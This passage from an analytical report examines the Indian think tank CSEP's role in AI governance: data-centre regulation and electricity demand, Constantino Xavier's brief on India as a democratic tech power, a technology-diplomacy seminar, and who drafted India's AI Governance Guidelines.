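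If data centres counted as carriage, the ministry for telecom networks would be in charge of them. It might require companies that rent out computing power to get telecom-style licences, which cloud companies are not used to needing. If data centres counted as content, the ministry that regulates what people may publish would also oversee the data centres where AI companies train their models. A single ministry would avoid the dispute, and under the present system MeitY would probably keep the lead.

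None of these arrangements covers all of a data centre's business. Its environmental impact counts as conduct. The researchers don't mention the power ministry in their summary, although a data centre needs a grid connection to open.

### Electricity for AI

The government's IndiaAI Mission offers subsidised access to more than 38,000 graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing, and aims for 100,000, according to the Press Information Bureau. In July 2026 the power ministry projected that AI data centres would add 26.3 gigawatts (GW) of electricity demand by 2031–32, nearly double its earlier estimate of 13.56 GW, according to Energetica India's *India's AI Data Centre Boom Set to Add 26.3 GW Load* (2026).

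Rahul Tongia, a senior fellow at CSEP, is well placed to examine such forecasts. He co-leads its energy group and works on renewable energy, electricity pricing and smart grids, which use information technology to manage the network better, according to CSEP's *Rahul Tongia* page. He was also technical adviser to the government's Smart Grid Task Force, according to the World Economic Forum's *Rahul Tongia* page. But neither he nor his colleagues seem to have published a study of data-centre electricity use, so there is no CSEP method or estimate to compare with the ministry's.

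The ministry's number needs that kind of scrutiny. BTW Media's *India projects 26.3GW AI data centre load by 2032* points out that the number comes from projects developers have proposed to state authorities, not from finished buildings. Developers may abandon some of these projects or propose the same one in several states.

India's data centres had about 1.5 GW of capacity in 2025 and used 10 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, according to Energetica India, so they ran at roughly three-quarters of full power on average. At the same rate, another 26.3 GW would use about 175 terawatt-hours a year by 2032. The same article separately forecasts that all Indian data centres will use 200 terawatt-hours in 2040, about 7% of the country's demand. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless growth almost stops after 2032 or many of the proposed projects never open.

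Officials seem fairly relaxed about data centres' total electricity demand. In October 2026, Ghanshyam Prasad, chair of the Central Electricity Authority, said that data-centre capacity could rise from under 2 GW to 24–26 GW and still account for a limited share of national demand, according to WebIndia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 2426 GW* (2026; the headline omits the dash in "24–26").

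The timing and location of the demand may cause more trouble. Samir Chandra Saxena, the head of India's grid operator, warned in February 2026 that data centres' power use is "highly spiky" and could make the grid unstable. Officials are considering putting new data centres far from big cities and close to wind and solar farms. This would relieve crowded transmission lines, but a data centre beside a solar farm would still need batteries or grid power at night. Those decisions would mostly involve the power ministry, the states and the electricity companies, and none of Maheshwari and Sharma's three options would change who makes them.

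## What part has CSEP played in India's AI governance debates?

CSEP's scholars have contributed mainly by writing and hosting discussions, and have said more about India's technology diplomacy (using foreign policy to shape the rules, partnerships and supply chains of new technologies) than about domestic AI rules. There is little evidence that they have changed policy. The committee that drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines had no member from CSEP, and the clearest link between a CSEP researcher and a government AI committee is one line in Maheshwari's biography.

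### Xavier's argument

Constantino Xavier directs the centre's foreign policy and security programme. He works mostly on India's relations with its neighbours, and CSEP's page on him doesn't list technology among his topics. He argues in a 2026 policy brief, *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, that India could anchor a democratic alternative to China's state-centred model of technology. The brief covers digital payments, telecoms and semiconductors as well as AI. It was published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, rather than by CSEP.

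Xavier starts with how India makes technology policy at home. In 2017 the Supreme Court declared privacy a fundamental right, which limited how the government could design the Aadhaar identity system. Parliament then took nearly six years to pass a data protection law, while companies, campaigners and opposition parties fought over the drafts. He considers this process slow and messy but "categorically democratic". He adds that officials looking abroad for a privacy model went to Washington and Brussels, not Beijing or Moscow. He bases this on his own confidential conversations with officials, so readers can't check it.

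He then describes three structural challenges that will affect whether India keeps siding with other democracies:

- **Geoeconomic.** Governments now use trade as a weapon, as with Donald Trump's tariffs and China's limits on rare-earth exports. Xavier sees no realistic prospect of a binding global treaty on AI. India's worst fear is that the United States and China will settle the rules between themselves.
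- **Political.** Populist movements are weakening democratic institutions and the state's capacity to regulate technology companies, which makes it easier for authoritarian methods to spread.
- **The international order.** The United States has retreated from multilateral agreements and from promoting democratic norms. The European Union is short of money and divided, and Japan, Australia, Canada and Britain lack India's size.

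Xavier considers the American retreat the most important of these, because it makes Indian officials wonder whether promoting democratic norms is worthwhile. China already supplies many developing countries with telecoms networks, payment systems and "smart city" technology, and is using that position to influence standards.

He thinks India could fill the gap because it has democratic institutions, a young population of nearly 1.5 billion with many engineers, a market that foreign companies badly want, and a growing ambition to lead. India hosted the G20 in 2023 and the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It shares its digital public infrastructure with other countries, trains thousands of foreign officials, and works with the United States, Japan and Australia on telecoms standards and quantum computing. One of his examples, India's membership of the international nuclear fusion project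 ITER, doesn't show a preference for democracies, since China and Russia are also members.

Xavier sketches three possible futures for India. In the democratic one, India works with other open societies to promote transparent and privacy-protecting technology. In the "agnostic" one, it stays flexible between the blocs. In the authoritarian one, it joins China and Russia in putting security and political control first. He believes India's default is still democratic. At home, whether that lasts depends on healthy institutions, a government willing to resist more state control, and strong oversight by courts and civil society. Abroad, it depends on whether developing countries want India's digital model and whether India can organise a group of democracies around it.

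The brief ends with a choice for American decision-makers, who can leave India and Europe to manage alone or rejoin them in building institutions and setting standards. Xavier doubts that President Trump shares these priorities and expects a narrower partnership that treats India mainly as a market. The brief does not list recommendations for India.

The magazine *India's World* published a response to Xavier, also titled *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, that summarizes his argument without critiquing it. It credits him with recommending that India expand its digital infrastructure projects in developing countries and preserve its privacy safeguards at home. He doesn't present these as recommendations, but they are reasonable inferences from the conditions he sets.

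### How well the argument holds up

Xavier himself raises India's record on internet freedom, which is a problem for the argument. He writes that India consistently ranks among the countries with the most government-ordered internet shutdowns, and that this directly contradicts its support for an open internet abroad. He also says India's rules for large platforms have in several respects favoured government access to data and politically connected businesses over privacy and accountability.

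He answers that India still governs technology much more like a democracy than like China or Russia. That is probably true of how India makes its laws, but a democratic parliament can also give the state sweeping powers. The 2023 data protection law, one of his main examples, lets the central government exempt its own agencies. The comparison with China is also a weak standard for a country that wants to set an example. A foreign government that wants to justify internet shutdowns could cite India as a precedent.

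Xavier says less about India's dependence on foreign chips and models, and doesn't include it among the unresolved tensions in India's position. He does say that an Indian language model would need massive investment to compete with American or Chinese ones, and calls India's research budgets meagre. The government is more direct. In the foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, wrote that a few global players hold most of the world's compute, data and models.

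A country can regulate technology it doesn't make, as the European Union does, and India's market gives it some of the same bargaining power. But if Xavier is right that governments now use trade as a weapon, a country that supplies India with chips could threaten to cut it off in a dispute over India's rules. This seems to be the biggest gap in the brief, because the United States could make such a threat and is also the partner he most wants for India.

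India's preference for non-alignment is equally hard to reconcile with Xavier's democratic scenario. He concedes that India has at times sided with China and Russia in UN negotiations on cybercrime and in internet governance forums. India belongs to BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, which both include China and Russia, and has also joined democratic technology coalitions. Xavier calls this hedging rational but says it makes India a less effective leader on norms. The same evidence fits his agnostic scenario at least as well as his democratic one. He could reply that India's closest technology partners are democracies, but India may have chosen them for their money and expertise.

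The argument also depends on what other countries adopt from India. Xavier writes that India appeals to developing countries partly because it doesn't attach political conditions to its aid. But that means a government can adopt an Indian-style payment system without a privacy law or an independent court to enforce it. India could export its digital infrastructure very successfully and still do little for democratic norms.

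### The seminar on technology diplomacy

The centre's interest in this subject began before Xavier's brief. In November 2018, Denmark's Casper Klynge, the world's first tech ambassador, spoke at a roundtable recorded in Brookings India's *Discussion with H.E. Casper Klynge, Denmark’s tech ambassador* (2018). Later, CSEP's *Tensions of Expertise and Capital* seminar covered taking India's digital public infrastructure to other developing countries with money from richer countries.

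The fullest discussion was a closed-door seminar on 13 March 2026, held with Ashoka University. Xavier runs the series with Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser. CSEP's *India’s Future in Geoeconomics, Emerging Technologies and Multilateral Governance* (2026) names five lead presenters, all from universities outside India:

- André Barrinha, University of Bath
- Courtney J. Fung, Macquarie University
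- Swati Srivastava, Purdue University
- Dennis Broeders, Leiden University
- Ian Johnstone, the Fletcher School at Tufts University

Arun Sukumar of Ashoka University moderated the discussion. People from embassies, the media, universities, think tanks and international NGOs also attended. The summary doesn't mention any serving Indian officials.

Participants in the discussion described a crowded and mostly informal system of global technology forums. One counted nearly 50 created since 2006, of which only one had produced a binding convention. Informal forums can adapt quickly, but smaller countries struggle to staff them all. Governments also lack expertise, partly because diplomats change jobs often. Participants suggested longer postings and regular contact with technical communities, and cited Denmark, France and the United States as countries that have appointed technology ambassadors.

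The participants thought India might have two to three years to set out a coherent AI strategy. One suggested that India could shape a "Delhi consensus" on data governance as an alternative to Silicon Valley's approach, with a reach like that of European privacy law. India's bargaining power would come from its huge online population, because AI systems need a continuous supply of data to improve. Using that power would require heavy spending on compute and data infrastructure. It could also conflict with privacy, since the data belongs to people whose consent Indian law is supposed to protect, but the summary doesn't discuss this.

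Some views in CSEP's summary are hard to reconcile, though it reports no open dispute and attributes no view to a named speaker. Participants said that flexible, issue-by-issue diplomacy protects India's autonomy. They also noted that India has yet to take the clear positions on new issues, such as lethal autonomous weapons, that a country hoping to lead would need to take. Some wanted India to form small coalitions, while others stressed that it should stay active in the United Nations.

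Seminar participants also viewed the United States differently from Xavier. In his brief, he calls Washington India's indispensable partner in democratic technology governance. Participants described it as pressing other countries to adopt American security standards, and saw more promise in cooperation with Europe. CSEP returned to the subject two months later at another closed-door meeting, with Manjari Chatterjee Miller, who leads the Council project that published Xavier's brief, as the speaker. According to CSEP's *The Future of the India-US Partnership and the International Order* (2026), participants asked whether the partnership could still be relied on to last and how technology could sustain it.

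### Who wrote India's AI guidelines

A small subcommittee set up in 2023 drafted the Guidelines, and MeitY published the draft in January 2025. MeitY received more than 2,500 submissions and in July 2025 appointed a new committee to review them and write the final text. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras, chaired it. Eight of the other ten members represented government bodies or programmes. The remaining two were Rahul Matthan of the law firm Trilegal and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry. The final Guidelines list no CSEP affiliation for any of the committee's members, and their table of contents has no acknowledgements section.

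The Guidelines cite four publications from Carnegie India, another New Delhi think tank, and none from CSEP. This is partly because of who was on the committee. Amlan Mohanty, a member listed as a fellow of NITI Aayog, wrote or co-wrote two of the four, and Matthan co-wrote a third. Timing probably mattered too, because Maheshwari presented *Governing Digital India* on 30 October 2025, days before the Guidelines came out.

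The Guidelines resemble the most cautious of Maheshwari and Sharma's three options, but the similarity is not evidence of influence. The January 2025 draft had already called for a "whole-of-government approach" nine months before Maheshwari's presentation, as the Centre for Internet & Society, another Indian research organisation, noted in its comments on the draft.

Think tanks and others sent MeitY submissions on the draft, but it is unclear whether CSEP did. A submission would be good evidence that CSEP took part, but a later change in the text that matched one of its distinctive proposals would be much better evidence of influence. It is also unclear what role, if any, CSEP had in the AI Impact Summit. Xavier's brief cites the summit as a sign of India's ambition and mentions no part for the centre.

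### Maheshwari's government committee

Deepak Maheshwari has served on "the government committees on AI and Accessibility", according to his CSEP page. His Outstanding Speakers Bureau page makes much the same claim. Neither page names the AI committee or gives a date, so it isn't possible to say what the committee produced.

Maheshwari may have served on one of four AI committees that MeitY formed in 2018. Zee Business' *IT Min forms 4 groups to deliberate on Artificial Intelligence* reports that they included company representatives, and he spent more than two decades in corporate policy jobs. SCC Online's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has released 4 Artificial Intelligence Committees* lists the committees' reports, which covered data platforms, national missions, skills and technological capabilities, and cybersecurity, safety, law and ethics. Neither article names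 him. If he did serve, it was before CSEP existed under that name, and his work there would be better evidence of his own standing than of the centre's.

### Access to the people who decide

The newest official AI bodies have no seats for independent think tanks. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), an order of 13 April, gives seats to Ravindran, to the director of IIT Gandhinagar and to representatives of three industry associations. MeitY's top civil servant chairs the committee, which advises a group of ministers and officials on AI governance. MeitY lists the chief economic adviser and the head of NITI Aayog among that group's members.

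The expert committee tracks new AI capabilities, identifies risks and gaps in regulation, and advises on AI diplomacy. Maheshwari had proposed a review committee with a broader job in Dataquest in January 2026, so the creation of the expert committee doesn't mean the government took up his idea.

CSEP's scholars have other ways to reach officials. Xavier regularly teaches at the government's training institutes for diplomats and military officers, and Rakesh Mohan sits on the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council. Former officials such as Menon and Shyamal Ghosh take part in the centre's seminars. An idea about AI could easily reach the government through these contacts, but private conversations leave little public record, and no official AI document described here credits CSEP with an idea.
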